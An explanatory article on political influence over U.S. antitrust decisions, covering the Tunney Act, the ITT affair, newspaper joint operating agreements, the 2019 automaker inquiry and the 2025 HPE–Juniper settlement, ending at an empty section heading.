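# Political influence over antitrust clearance and the risk of trading AI safety exemptions for favor

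## Antitrust permission and the Tunney Act, 1971 to 2004

U.S. antitrust law bars competitors from agreeing to restrain trade and bars companies from merging if the merger threatens to reduce competition substantially. Federal officials can still let such plans go ahead by leaving a merger alone, settling a lawsuit against it, or telling competitors that the government does not intend to challenge their joint plan. Congress can go further and exempt a whole class of agreements from the antitrust laws.

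Companies lobby for these permissions, and critics have accused some of buying them. The most famous accusation, from 1972, concerns the conglomerate International Telephone and Telegraph (ITT). A recent one concerns Hewlett Packard Enterprise's (HPE) purchase of Juniper Networks, a rival maker of networking equipment. The Justice Department sued to stop that deal and then settled in 2025, and a federal judge approved the settlement in August 2026. Advocates also campaigned that year for a new exemption for AI safety agreements, in which competing AI developers would share risk information, adopt common precautions or slow development. The basic rules on antitrust settlements and exemptions took shape between 1890 and 2004.

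### What the law forbids and who can sue

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade. Read literally, that would cover nearly any business contract, so courts have confined it to unreasonable restraints. They condemn a few kinds of agreement outright, above all price-fixing between competitors, and weigh the effects of most others. Section 1 requires an agreement, so two competitors that agree to shelve their products may well violate it, while a company that decides alone to shelve a product does not.

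Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 forbids acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly" (U.S. Code, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*). Because the statute says "may", the government need not wait for prices to rise before challenging a merger. Under the case law that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied to HPE and Juniper in its *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026), it is enough that a merger creates an appreciable danger of higher prices later.

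Officials and judges make that forecast partly with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which measures how concentrated a market is by adding up the squares of each company's percentage share. If four companies hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a market, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100, or 3,000. If the two smallest merge, the shares become 40, 30 and 30, and the index rises to 3,400. Under guidelines that the federal agencies issued in 2023, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated, and the agencies presume that a merger in such a market is unlawful if it raises the index by more than 100 points. The guidelines do not bind judges, but judges often find them persuasive.

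Several kinds of plaintiff can enforce these laws. The Justice Department sues through its Antitrust Division, and it alone can bring criminal charges under the Sherman Act. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a separate agency, shares merger enforcement with the department. Private parties can sue for treble damages, which are three times their proven losses, or for an order to stop the conduct. State attorneys general can sue too. The Colorado Department of Law (2025), commenting for twenty attorneys general on *United States v. Hewlett Packard Enterprise Co. and Juniper Networks, Inc.*, described the states as "co-equal enforcers" of federal antitrust law. When the U.S. Attorney General sues over conduct that might also give a state a claim, federal law requires him or her to notify the state and, on request, share investigative files as far as the law permits.

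Career lawyers and economists in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division first investigate a merger and make a recommendation to the deputies of the Assistant Attorney General, who heads the Division and requires Senate confirmation. The Assistant Attorney General ranks below the Associate Attorney General, the Deputy Attorney General, the Attorney General and, finally, the President. A company that fails to persuade officials at one level can try those at the next.

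### Permission from officials and permission from Congress

Antitrust officials often give permission by doing nothing. Under a 1976 law, companies that plan a large merger must notify the government and wait. If officials open an investigation and then close it, the companies can complete the deal, and no judge reviews the decision. Closing an investigation is one form of clearance, the general term for a decision to let a merger proceed, with or without conditions.

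A consent decree comes later, once the Justice Department has sued. The two sides write a settlement, and a judge enters it as a binding court order. It may contain a structural remedy, which requires the merging companies to sell part of their business, or a behavioral remedy, which requires the merged company to do something, such as license software to a competitor, or to refrain from doing something.

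Companies planning joint conduct that falls short of a merger can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. They describe what they propose to do, and the Department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The Department can later change its position.

An exemption gives stronger protection. It is a rule or official grant that protects an agreement between competitors from antitrust liability. Congress can write it as an affirmative defense, which lets companies act without prior approval but requires them to prove in court, if sued, that they meet the terms of the statute. Or Congress can require certification, so that the exemption takes effect only when an official approves the particular agreement. Export certificates and agreements under the Defense Production Act require such approval.

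Clearance and exemption differ most in whom they bind. A clearance binds, at most, the federal officials who gave it. Even when the Justice Department settles a case, Title 15 requires it to tell the public which remedies remain open to private plaintiffs, and the time limit on related state and private claims stops running while the government's case is pending and for a year afterwards. In 1988, California sued over American Stores' purchase of Lucky Stores, a competing supermarket chain, even though the FTC had already settled with American Stores. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that a state could ask a judge to break up a merger that federal officials had let through. A settlement can still make other plaintiffs' cases harder to prove. If the government wins at trial, they can use the judgment as prima facie evidence, meaning evidence that suffices unless the defendant rebuts it, but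 they cannot use a consent decree that way if it was entered before any testimony.

An antitrust exemption changes the law that all plaintiffs rely on. Labor unions have had one since 1914, when Congress provided that "[n]othing contained in the antitrust laws shall be construed to forbid" their existence and operation. That provision bars an employer's treble-damages claim as well as a federal prosecution. If officials clear a merger for a bad reason, a state or an injured competitor can still sue. But if they certify an agreement for a bad reason under a statute that covers all plaintiffs, opponents may be able to challenge only the certificate itself.

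The states' right to sue after a clearance is a real check, but not a reliable one in every case. Merger trials are expensive, and the Colorado comment concedes that when states bring no case of their own, they look to the federal government to litigate or settle on the merits.

### The ITT affair

Between 1961 and 1968 ITT acquired or merged with more than 100 companies, in businesses from baking to hotels, and became the eleventh-largest corporation in the country. Such conglomerates puzzled antitrust officials because when a telecommunications company buys an insurer, no market loses a competitor, and concentration, now measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, does not change.

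Richard McLaren, who became Assistant Attorney General for antitrust in 1969, still thought such mergers dangerous. *Politics, Policy, and Antitrust* (Baker and Niefer, 2026), the fullest recent account of what followed, describes McLaren, a Chicago litigator with no political background, as believing that distant managers were swallowing up sound regional companies. He told Congress that he would risk losing cases rather than wait for new legislation. He challenged three ITT acquisitions: Canteen, a food-service company; Grinnell, which made fire alarms; and Hartford Fire Insurance.

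President Nixon disliked the program. In March 1969 he asked Attorney General John Mitchell to keep a close watch on the Department's "trustbusters". A White House task force under the economist George Stigler dismissed concerns about conglomerates' effect on competition as "makeweights". Mitchell, Nixon's former law partner and campaign manager, nonetheless backed McLaren in public. He recused himself from the ITT cases because his law firm had represented the company, so his deputy, Richard Kleindienst, supervised them.

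McLaren faced opposition in the courts as well as the White House. In 1970 a federal judge in Connecticut dismissed the Grinnell case, holding that Section 7 required harm to competition in a specific market and that a general rise in economic concentration was not enough. McLaren wanted to appeal to the Supreme Court.

On April 19, 1971, Nixon telephoned Kleindienst and told him, "The order is to leave the God damned thing alone." He also threatened to have McLaren out of office within the hour. The House Judiciary Committee (1974) later transcribed the recording for its impeachment inquiry. A second transcript, from the Nixon Presidential Library, includes Kleindienst's half of the call. Kleindienst said the brief was due the next day and asked whether Nixon was ordering him not to file it. Nixon answered that the order was to drop the thing, and hung up as Kleindienst began to reply, "I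 think I understand."

The order lasted two days. On April 21 Mitchell, although he had recused himself, told Nixon in the Oval Office that stopping the appeal would be "a bad political mistake". He added that he was not talking about the merits. "I don't give a damn about the merits either," Nixon answered, according to the Nixon Presidential Library's *Tape Subject Log*. Mitchell warned that Solicitor General Erwin Griswold, who argues the government's cases in the Supreme Court, would quit, and that the Senate would investigate. Nixon gave way. Mitchell also said that there were "other ways of working this out" and that he thought they could "get rid of this ITT thing", which could be taken as a hint of what was coming.

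The Department filed its opening papers in the Supreme Court in May. In July it lost the Canteen case as well. It then dropped the Grinnell appeal and settled all three cases that summer. ITT agreed to sell Canteen and the fire-protection division of Grinnell. It could keep Hartford, the company it most wanted, if it sold the home builder Levitt and Sons, the car-rental company Avis and Hamilton Life Insurance. ITT would also have to prove in advance that certain future acquisitions would not lessen competition.

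On February 29, 1972, the newspaper columnist Jack Anderson alleged that the Department had settled in exchange for $400,000 toward that year's Republican National Convention, which the party then planned to hold in San Diego. He relied on a memo, purportedly from the ITT lobbyist Dita Beard, that linked the money to the settlement. That spring, Time's *The ITT Affair* described the charge as "so far unproved". According to a paper in favor of Kleindienst, from the archive of the SEC Historical Society (1972), however, ITT had guaranteed financial support to the City of San Diego, where it owned several hotels, so that the city could bid for its first major convention. The same paper maintained that every witness except Anderson had questioned or denied the memo's contents or authenticity.

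Kleindienst had just won the Senate Judiciary Committee's unanimous support to succeed Mitchell as Attorney General when he asked it to reopen his hearings so that he could answer the column. McLaren, by then a federal judge in Chicago, testified under oath that he first learned of the convention from the newspapers. Beard left for Colorado before she could testify, reportedly in the care of the White House "plumbers", as Time wrote the following year. The committee eventually heard her. Kleindienst, also under oath, said that the White House had made no suggestions to him about how to handle the ITT mergers, and he did not mention the call of April 19. The Senate confirmed him in June 1972 by 64 votes to 19.

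The recordings implicated Kleindienst, and the House Judiciary Committee's impeachment report concluded that both he and Mitchell had given false testimony about Nixon's part in the cases. In 1974 Kleindienst pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor for failing to testify fully. Special Prosecutor Leon Jaworski had decided against a felony charge, in part because Kleindienst had helped with other Watergate matters, and three members of Jaworski's ITT task force resigned in protest.

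Nobody has shown that ITT bought its settlement. Baker and Niefer argue that McLaren settled on the merits as he saw them, and their best evidence is that the government had lost twice in court and still obtained large divestitures. Griswold testified that he expected to lose all three cases and thought the settlement extremely favorable. Archibald Cox, the first Watergate Special Prosecutor, who had no reason to favor the administration, also thought it a good bargain for the government. In 1972 the Connecticut court reviewed the Hartford and Grinnell decrees and found "no showing whatever" of bad faith by the Department.

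This verdict warrants caution. Baker was McLaren's colleague in the Antitrust Division and relies partly on his own memory. The Connecticut judge ruled before the White House recordings became public. ITT got Hartford, its main aim, and Time's *Reopening ITT* reports that some outside experts thought a Supreme Court decision might have been harsher on the company. Also, Nixon said on April 19, 1971 that McLaren was "not going to be a judge, either", but McLaren became one within a year.

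The recordings prove less than Anderson charged. They prove that Nixon ordered his officials to abandon a particular case and threatened the job of the man who had brought it, but they do not tie that order to money. Parts of the same conversation count against such a link. Nixon said of Harold Geneen, ITT's chief executive, "he's no contributor", and complained at length about antitrust officials who hated business. The Colorado comment on HPE and Juniper says that ITT pledged its $400,000 and that Nixon "subsequently" ordered the Department to let a merger proceed. That account implies a clearer case of corruption than the recordings support, and it omits that Nixon withdrew the order.

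### What Congress did about it

Suspicion was enough to lead Congress to pass a law. Before 1974, judges approved antitrust settlements almost automatically. *Mocking the Public Interest*, an article in the *Vermont Law Review*, calls this rubber-stamping. Senator John Tunney of California wanted to end the practice and bring lobbying into the open, and he quoted Justice Louis Brandeis's line that sunlight is the best of disinfectants. President Ford signed Tunney's bill, the Antitrust Procedures and Penalties Act, in December 1974. Lawyers call it the Tunney Act.

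When the Justice Department files a proposed consent decree, the Act requires it to publish the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, at least 60 days before the decree takes effect. The Department must also make available any documents it considered "determinative" in formulating the proposal, and run summaries in newspapers on seven days over two weeks.

The government must issue a competitive impact statement with the proposal, explaining publicly what it has agreed to. The statement must describe the case, the alleged violation, the proposed relief and its expected effect on competition, the remedies private plaintiffs still have, and how the decree can be modified. Two other requirements bear directly on political influence. The government must explain "any unusual circumstances" that gave rise to the proposal, and it must describe and evaluate the alternatives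 it "actually considered". If the Department had wanted a large divestiture and then accepted a small one, it would have to describe both in the statement.

Within ten days of the filing, each defendant must give the court a description of every written or oral communication that it, or anyone acting for it, had with any federal officer or employee "concerning or relevant to" the proposal. Before the judge enters the decree, the defendant must certify that the list is complete. The defendant need not report communications that involved only its counsel of record (the lawyers who formally represent it in the case) and the Attorney General or Justice Department employees. Counsel of record can therefore negotiate with the Antitrust Division for months without the defendant having to disclose those talks. But the defendant must report the contact if an executive or lobbyist joins the meeting,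 or if the lawyer calls the White House.

The exception makes some sense, since settlement talks would be hard to conduct if every telephone call became a public record. The larger gap is that defendants must disclose what they said to officials, but no one must disclose what officials said to one another. Under the Act, ITT would have had to list its approaches to the White House about a settlement, but nobody would have had to list Nixon's call to Kleindienst.

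Anyone may send written comments for 60 days. The Department must consider them, respond, and file both the comments and its response with the court. Then the judge must decide whether the decree is "in the public interest". The statute's factors include the decree's effect on competition, how long it lasts, how the government can enforce it, the likely effects of the alternatives, the decree's impact on the public and on people who claim injury from the alleged violation, and the public benefit, if any, of a trial.

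For this inquiry, judges may take testimony from officials and experts, appoint a special master (an outside lawyer or expert who investigates for the court), seek advice from other agencies, and let outsiders take part, either as friends of the court or as full parties who can examine witnesses and documents. The Act requires none of these steps and sets no penalty for breaking its procedural rules. In 1981 the federal appeals court for the western states upheld a decree even though the government had filed its responses to comments late.

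### Microsoft, the "mockery" standard and the 2004 amendment

In 1994, a case against Microsoft raised the question of how closely a judge may examine an antitrust settlement. On July 15, the government accused Microsoft of violating the Sherman Act and filed a proposed settlement the same day, according to trial judge Stanley Sporkin's *Memorandum Opinion*. Sporkin refused to approve the decree, and the Justice Department and Microsoft, nominally opponents, appealed together.

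Joel Klein, arguing for the government, told the appeals court that Sporkin had rejected the decree largely because of practices that the government had chosen, in its "sole and uncompromised discretion", not to challenge (transcript, U.S. Department of Justice, *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation*). His objection has some force, because prosecutors decide what to charge, and a judge who holds out for a broader case is in effect writing the complaint. But if judges may consider only the harms the government alleges, officials who want to protect a company can do so by alleging less.

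In June 1995 the appeals court reversed, and a different judge entered the decree that August. Silberman (1995), in *United States of America, Appellant*, wrote for the court that a judge need not accept a decree that makes a mockery of judicial power, but that short of this the Tunney Act did not let a judge take over the role of the Attorney General. The passage answered an objection that the government had sued too narrowly, but the "mockery" phrase became the general test for antitrust settlements. The test is very easy to meet, because hardly any settlement drafted by competent lawyers will make a mockery of judicial power on its face.

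Nine years later, in 2004, Congress objected and amended the Act. It found that limiting judges to the "mockery" test would "misconstrue the meaning and Congressional intent" of the original Act. It changed "may" to "shall", so that judges must consider the public-interest factors, and added to those factors the decree's effect on competition in the relevant market and whether its terms are ambiguous. It also clarified that the disclosure duty covers contacts by a defendant's own officers, directors, employees and agents.

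But the amendment provides that nothing in the public-interest section requires a judge to hold an evidentiary hearing or to let anyone intervene. It also changed a little-noticed phrase. The 1974 text let judges weigh "any other considerations bearing upon the adequacy" of the decree, whereas the current text refers to "any other competitive considerations". If lobbyists obtained a settlement through their friends in office, that is important to a judge reviewing it, but it is less clear that it counts as a competitive consideration. The HPE–Juniper court held that it could not reject a decree solely because of concerns about the process behind it.

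### Where the Act stops

All of these duties apply only when the United States submits a "proposal for a consent judgment" in a civil antitrust case. If officials close an investigation without suing, or sue and then give up, there is no proposal, so the Act requires no impact statement, comment period or list of meetings. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a plaintiff can drop a lawsuit without the judge's permission if the other parties sign, and a company has every reason to sign once the government stops opposing its merger. The Act also does not cover FTC settlements, which follow the agency's own procedure.

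The government's freedom to drop a case also weakens review of the settlements that the Act does cover, because a judge can reject a decree but cannot make the government try the case. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California therefore compared the HPE–Juniper settlement with outcomes that included no relief at all, and even a modest remedy looks acceptable next to no relief.

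Other protections of the period after Watergate were matters of practice, which a later administration can abandon without asking Congress. The Attorney General no longer had to approve every civil antitrust complaint, and in late 1974 Attorney General William Saxbe did not tell the White House before approving the lawsuit that eventually broke up AT&T. In the 1980s President Reagan ordered the Antitrust Division to close a grand jury investigation of transatlantic airlines because it was angering the British Prime Minister. The administration disclosed the decision, although the Tunney Act did not require it to. Baker and Niefer offer this as an example of acceptable openness, which is hard to reconcile with their view that the White House should never involve itself in a criminal antitrust investigation.

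Business review letters and exemptions are even further removed from the Tunney Act's requirements. An official who certifies an agreement between competitors does not submit a decree to a judge, and the companies that request the certificate do not have to give a court a list of the people who lobbied for it, unless the statute creating the exemption separately requires one.

The Tunney Act would not cover even Nixon's order of April 19, 1971, when he told Kleindienst to drop the Grinnell appeal. Had Kleindienst obeyed, the trial court's ruling would have stood, ITT would have kept all of Grinnell, and there would have been no consent decree in that case for a judge to review. Congress chose to regulate settlements, although by most accounts the government did rather well in the ITT settlement.

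## Newspaper exemptions and the automaker inquiry, 1970 to 2020

In July 1970, a year before the ITT settlement, President Nixon signed a law that lets the Attorney General exempt newspaper agreements from the antitrust laws by certifying them one at a time. Four automakers had no such protection when they accepted emissions terms from California in 2019. The Antitrust Division began investigating them the day after President Trump attacked the arrangement on Twitter.

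### How the newspaper exemption works

In a joint operating agreement, two competing newspapers combine their business operations but keep separate newsrooms. They share presses, set advertising and subscription prices together, and divide the revenue. Newspapers began making these agreements in the 1930s, and 22 existed by 1966, according to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondent* (1989). Setting prices together is normally illegal price fixing, but courts had generally tolerated the newspapers' agreements under the failing-company defense, which permits an otherwise illegal deal if one company is about to fail and has no other suitable buyer.

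The Justice Department then challenged an agreement between two papers in Tucson, Arizona, and won in the Supreme Court in 1969. The Court reasoned that a newspaper could hardly be about to fail if its competitor was willing to split future profits with it. By that logic almost no joint operating agreement could qualify, since every one involves a willing competitor.

Congress passed the Newspaper Preservation Act to overturn the decision. The Act was based on the theory that a paper that loses readers also loses advertisers, and then loses still more readers as a result, so a city's second paper tends to fail once it falls well behind. Congress required the Attorney General's prior written consent for new agreements. The Attorney General must first find that at least one of the two applicants is a failing newspaper and that approval would "effectuate the policy and purpose" of the Act, which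 is to keep the press editorially independent and competitive.

A newspaper counts as failing if it is in "probable danger of financial failure", whatever its "ownership or affiliations", so a paper that belongs to a rich chain can qualify. Its owners also do not have to look for a buyer first. When papers in Seattle applied, government lawyers advised in the Department of Justice's *Application for Approval of a Joint Operating Arrangement* (1982) that the Attorney General could approve the deal even though nobody had offered the failing paper for sale.

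The Act does not provide for judicial review, so opponents have to sue under the general statute on agency decisions, and a judge considers only whether the approval was "arbitrary and capricious". The approved papers still may not engage in predatory pricing or anything else that would be illegal for a single company.

The evidence that the Act was a political trade is poor. In the familiar account, the Nixon administration opposed the bill until Richard Berlin, chief executive of the Hearst newspaper company, wrote to the President, and grateful publishers then backed Nixon in the 1972 election. The claim that Berlin's letter caused the reversal appears on Knowledge (XXG), a garbled copy of a Wikipedia article and a weak source for a claim about a president's motives. If Berlin did write and Nixon did then change sides, that would establish successful lobbying but not a bargain. Most newspapers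 that endorsed a candidate in 1972 chose Nixon, but most had also chosen him in 1960 and 1968, before the Act passed.

### The Detroit application

The best-documented use of the power came in Detroit, then the country's fifth-largest newspaper market. Knight-Ridder owned the Free Press and Gannett owned the News. In May 1986 they asked Attorney General Edwin Meese to approve a joint operating agreement, naming the Free Press as the failing paper. The Free Press had operating losses of $81 million between 1979 and 1986, and in 1986 the News took in $61 million more in advertising revenue than the Free Press. But the News had also lost about $40 million since 1980, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meese Approves Rescue Plan for Detroit Papers*.

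Both papers charged low prices, and neither wanted to raise them alone for fear of losing readers and advertisers to the other. Opponents of the deal argued in the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) that the papers were unprofitable solely because each had cut prices to drive the other out of business.

In July 1986 the Assistant Attorney General for antitrust recommended that Meese not approve the agreement at that point, and suggested a hearing on the disputed facts. Meese sent the case to an administrative law judge, an official who hears evidence within the executive branch. The newspapers, the Antitrust Division, the main newspaper unions and the mayor of Detroit took part.

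In December 1987 the judge recommended that Meese refuse the exemption. He found that the newspapers were in a stalemate, not a downward spiral. Knight-Ridder's chairman had testified that he would recommend closing the Free Press if the application failed, and Gannett's officials had testified that the News would not raise its prices on its own. The judge did not think this testimony proved that the Free Press was doomed. He thought the companies might change their strategies once they knew they could not have an exemption, and he wanted to let the market take its course.

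Meese approved the agreement on August 8, 1988. He accepted the judge's findings of fact but drew a different conclusion. He reasoned that the Free Press would have failed long before without millions of dollars from its parent company. It could not save itself by raising prices, because it was already the more expensive paper and the News had good business reasons to keep its own prices low. Only a joint increase, which was illegal without the exemption, would make both papers profitable. He gave some weight to the chairman's threat to close the paper, but said it was not "undue weight". He also found that the losses came from a genuine fight for dominance and not from a plan to qualify for an exemption.

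The two men disagreed mainly about whether the companies were bluffing. Refusing the exemption would have kept two independent, competing newspapers in Detroit if the threat was a bluff, but left the city with only one if it was real. An official in Meese's position cannot easily test such a threat, because the companies making it also decide whether to carry it out, and the prospect of an exemption gives them a reason to sound desperate.

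A citizens' group sued and lost in the trial court. In January 1989 a divided appeals court upheld Meese's decision in an opinion by Silberman, who later wrote the Microsoft decision on the Tunney Act. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then an appeals judge, dissented. The majority found the phrase "probable danger of financial failure" unclear and deferred to Meese, who read it to mean that the paper's losses probably could not be reversed. Courts usually read antitrust exemptions narrowly, but the majority would not overturn a reasonable application of the Act on that basis. It also held that Meese had adequately addressed the risk that newspapers would compete recklessly if they knew the loser could count on an exemption.

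In 2024 the Supreme Court ended that kind of deference on the meaning of a statute. But judges still review an official's assessment of the facts leniently, and the Detroit case depended largely on a prediction about what two companies would do.

Justice William Brennan temporarily blocked the agreement in March 1989, and the full U.S. Supreme Court took the case. The justices split evenly in *Michigan Citizens for an Independent Press v. Thornburgh* (1989). A tie leaves the lower court's ruling in place but sets no national precedent, so the Court never settled how much freedom the Act gives an Attorney General.

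While Meese was deciding, the Miami Herald, another Knight-Ridder paper, announced that it would not run cartoons of him. Its editor, Jim Hampton, explained that "a cartoon can't say 'on the other hand'", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Decision on Merger Pending, Paper Scrubs Meese Cartoons*. The Herald had often published editorials about Meese, and it told its readers about the conflict. This is good evidence that a pending application can change how a newspaper treats the official deciding it, but not that Meese asked for gentler treatment or was influenced by it.

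Meese overrode an adverse recommendation and gave reasons that two courts accepted. No court found that he did the companies a favor for political reasons, but the lawsuit was badly suited to finding out. Under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard, a judge looks for a rational connection between the facts and the decision, and a capable lawyer can usually supply one whatever the real motive was.

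The Detroit agreement lasted until December 28, 2025. By then it was the last one functioning in the country, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Can Two Detroit Papers Survive a Split?* (2026). Staff at the News promised a new newspaper war. Within a month, the owner of the Free Press had bought the News (Dickson, *Detroit's Newspaper War Is Officially Over*, 2026).

### Four automakers without an exemption

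In July 2019 Ford, Volkswagen, Honda and BMW accepted emissions standards looser than California's existing rules but stricter than the national ones the Trump administration was proposing. The administration was also trying to take away California's power to set its own standards.

If the four automakers had agreed with one another on which cars to build, they might have violated Section 1 of the Sherman Act. They had two possible defenses. The state-action doctrine protects anticompetitive conduct that follows from a state's deliberate policy, and the Noerr-Pennington doctrine protects companies that jointly lobby the government. Companies cannot obtain advance certification that either defense applies. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that companies gain no immunity merely because government employees knew of their plan and tacitly approved it.

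On June 24, 2020, John W. Elias, a career lawyer who had been the Antitrust Division's chief of staff until October 2018, criticized the automaker investigation before Congress. His account (Elias 2020, *Testimony of John W. Elias*) relied partly on what he had seen and partly on what colleagues had told him. On August 21, 2019, Trump tweeted that Henry Ford would be disappointed in successors who would not fight California's regulators. The next day, Elias testified, the Division's political leaders told staff to open an investigation immediately. The lawyers assigned to it doubted its legal basis and asked for more time, but Makan Delrahim, the Assistant Attorney General for antitrust, wrote to the automakers anyway.

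When a congressman asked whether the Division had acted in bad faith to please the President, Elias answered that the coincidence in time "could lead to the inference". He also said the investigation did not appear to be in good faith, because career staff had seen "very obvious defenses".

The Department had defended itself five days earlier in a letter to Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat. It said the Division had reason to suspect an agreement among competitors because the companies' published terms had a single signature block and the words "we all agree". It added that declining to investigate collusion because its goals were popular would itself be political.

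Whitehouse (2020) asked the Department's Inspector General to investigate. He emphasized Delrahim's remark at a Senate hearing that "I have nothing. That's the purpose of an investigation", which he presented as an admission that the case had no factual basis. In the transcript he attached, Delrahim was answering a narrower question about whether he had information that the companies had agreed on prices.

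### What the Inspector General found

The fullest account of the decision came four years later, in the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Preliminary Review of Allegations Concerning the Antitrust Division's Handling of the Automakers* (2024). Investigators interviewed Delrahim and several of his staff and read thousands of documents. They found that Delrahim and Deputy Attorney General Jeffrey Rosen had attended a meeting about the automakers' deal on July 30, 2019, three weeks before the tweets. In a draft memo completed on August 6, career lawyers called the deal potentially unlawful and tentatively rejected the likely defenses. The lawyer who supervised the memo said nobody had told him what to conclude.

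Delrahim testified that he had only wanted to ask the companies some questions, and that his staff had told him this required an open investigation. He returned from several weeks of travel on August 21. The next afternoon, a senior aide gave the supervising lawyer less than two hours to turn the draft into a formal opening memo. Delrahim denied that the tweets played any part, though he admitted that the timing "look[ed] bad".

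So Trump's tweets did not start the inquiry, but there were earlier signs of what he wanted. On August 5 a senior official in the Department's environmental division emailed antitrust officials about the administration's own unfinished emissions rule. The official wrote that the President had complained about the delay at a White House meeting a little over a week earlier, and that colleagues were "thinking creatively" about how to counter certain states and car companies. According to notes from August 2, Rosen had asked the environmental lawyers whether they could allege that automakers were making agreements in restraint of trade.

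On August 15 the same environmental official sent an email complaining about opponents who wanted to "stick a finger in the eye of the President" and asking whether the Division might issue subpoenas. Delrahim's aide was so offended that he protested to the Deputy Attorney General's office that day. Delrahim said he had not received the email and was "100 percent against" it.

The Inspector General called these emails troubling but found no evidence that they affected the Division's decision or that the Division had discussed the automakers with the White House. The office concluded that the evidence of improper influence was insufficient to justify a wider review, but it did not find that politics played no role. It could not compel former employees to testify, and the person who wrote the emails declined an interview. Witnesses could not recall who first raised the automakers' deal on July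 30, and the office admitted that it never got a complete explanation for the rush on August 22.

Career staff disagreed among themselves, which complicates Elias's account. The lawyer who supervised the memo stood by his legal analysis, although he called the preparation for the investigation "inappropriately abbreviated". The enforcement lawyers who inherited the case argued in their own memo of September 12 that the automakers had a "powerful" Noerr-Pennington defense. Delrahim's position also had reasonable support from a European case, in which regulators later obtained a settlement of €875 million from a group that included some of the same companies, over an agreement not to compete on emissions technology.

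The investigation was light. The Division met with the companies and sent each a formal demand asking only whether it had agreed with the others. Each answered that it had not. The companies had told the Division that they dealt with California separately, and the Division closed the case in January 2020 without taking action.

The Division had the sworn answers by November 8, 2019, and a colleague of Elias expected to close the case by Thanksgiving. Instead, Elias testified, political leaders told staff to examine California's announcement that it would buy state vehicles only from automakers that met its standards. The state bought fewer than 2,700 vehicles a year. That instruction is hard to reconcile with Delrahim's explanation that he only wanted to know whether the companies had colluded. If Elias's account is accurate, the instruction is better evidence of a political motive than the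 timing of the tweets, but the Inspector General's report does not discuss it.

### The cannabis mergers

Elias also testified about ten investigations of mergers between cannabis companies. He said Attorney General William Barr ordered the first full review in March 2019 because Barr disliked the cannabis business, after career staff had advised that the merger was unlikely to harm competition. Full reviews are burdensome, and the companies in that merger handed over 1.3 million documents before their deal collapsed. In another case, the merged company would have had 0.35 percent of the market. Elias said Delrahim had acknowledged to staff that the industry was unpopular "on the fifth floor", where Barr had his offices. Delrahim called the testimony misleading and wrote that Elias had no first-hand involvement in the cannabis reviews, according to the National Law Review.

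The Department's internal ethics office had already cleared the Division of similar charges by two anonymous whistleblowers, but its review covered only cannabis, not the automakers. Ragsdale (2020), the office's director, found that officials had good reason to ask for more information because the cannabis industry was new to the Division and growing fast. He relied on written submissions and documents, and he mentioned no interviews in his memorandum.

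Ragsdale also concluded that the Division would have broken no law, regulation or Department policy even if the allegations were true, including the allegation that the Department's leaders ordered the reviews out of hostility to the industry. On his reading, an official could impose a costly investigation on two merging companies because he disliked their business, and this would not be a violation.

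## The HPE–Juniper settlement and the dismissals, 2025

In January 2025 the Justice Department sued to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) from buying Juniper Networks. It settled in June, less than two weeks before trial, on terms that the Antitrust Division's leaders had rejected earlier that month. Roger Alford, formerly the Division's second-ranking official, accused the Department's leaders of rewarding HPE, which had hired their friends. Elias's accusation five years earlier was that the Department's leaders had burdened companies they disliked.

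The public knows an unusual amount about how this happened because twelve states and the District of Columbia joined the court's review of the settlement and spent almost three months collecting documents and questioning witnesses under oath. In August 2026 Judge P. Casey Pitts of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the results and wrote that the Department and HPE did not "meaningfully contest" the states' narrative. That falls short of an admission, since the Department argued that the negotiations were irrelevant to the court's decision and so had little reason to dispute the states' account of them. Several of the most striking details also come from Alford alone, whom the Department had fired.

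### The case against the merger

HPE agreed in January 2024 to buy Juniper for about $14 billion. Both companies sold wireless networks to offices, hospitals and universities, which need software that can manage thousands of access points. Cisco led the U.S. market with about 48 percent, followed by HPE with 15 to 17 percent and Juniper with 7 to 9 percent, according to *United States v. Hewlett Packard Enterprise Co., et al* (2025), the Department of Justice's public notice of the settlement. American customers had fewer alternatives than customers abroad, because federal law keeps out the Chinese manufacturer Huawei.

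Juniper was small but growing quickly. In 2019 it bought the startup Mist Systems, whose software uses artificial intelligence to find network faults. By the end of 2021, Juniper's share of the North American market had risen from 1.7 to 6.5 percent. HPE executives started a training program called "Beat Mist", and one sales executive told his teams that there were no rules in street fights and signed off with "KILL MIST". When the Department sued on January 30, 2025, it argued that HPE was buying a competitor it had failed to beat.

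The case was reasonable but not overwhelming. If companies with 16 and 8 percent of a market merge, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index rises by 256 points (24² minus 16² minus 8²), well above the guidelines' threshold of 100. But the combined company would have had less than 30 percent of the market, the share at which courts generally presume a merger is illegal.

Pitts wrote that during the 2024 investigation the Division's own staff "apparently may have recommended against bringing a challenge". HPE's lawyer, Samuel Liversidge, said at a hearing in March 2026 that the Division's current head had confirmed the recommendation in a speech, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2026). Pitts asked the Department's lawyer, Henry Su, whether this was true, and Su declined to answer because the question concerned internal deliberations.

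Liversidge also said that a year of investigation had found no customer or competitor who opposed the merger, and that fourteen other jurisdictions had reviewed it without challenging it. Pitts was skeptical, saying he would have expected Cisco to object if the merger would really help HPE compete with it. He also thought that foreign agencies might have left the matter to the Americans, or seen less danger in markets where Huawei competes.

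If Liversidge was right about the staff, the dispute that followed was not the usual case of politicians overruling career experts. As Pitts understood HPE's account, Omeed Assefi, a senior Division official, had already overruled the staff in order to sue. Gail Slater and Alford, who led the opposition to the settlement, were themselves Trump appointees.

### The lobbyists and the "Invest in America" plan

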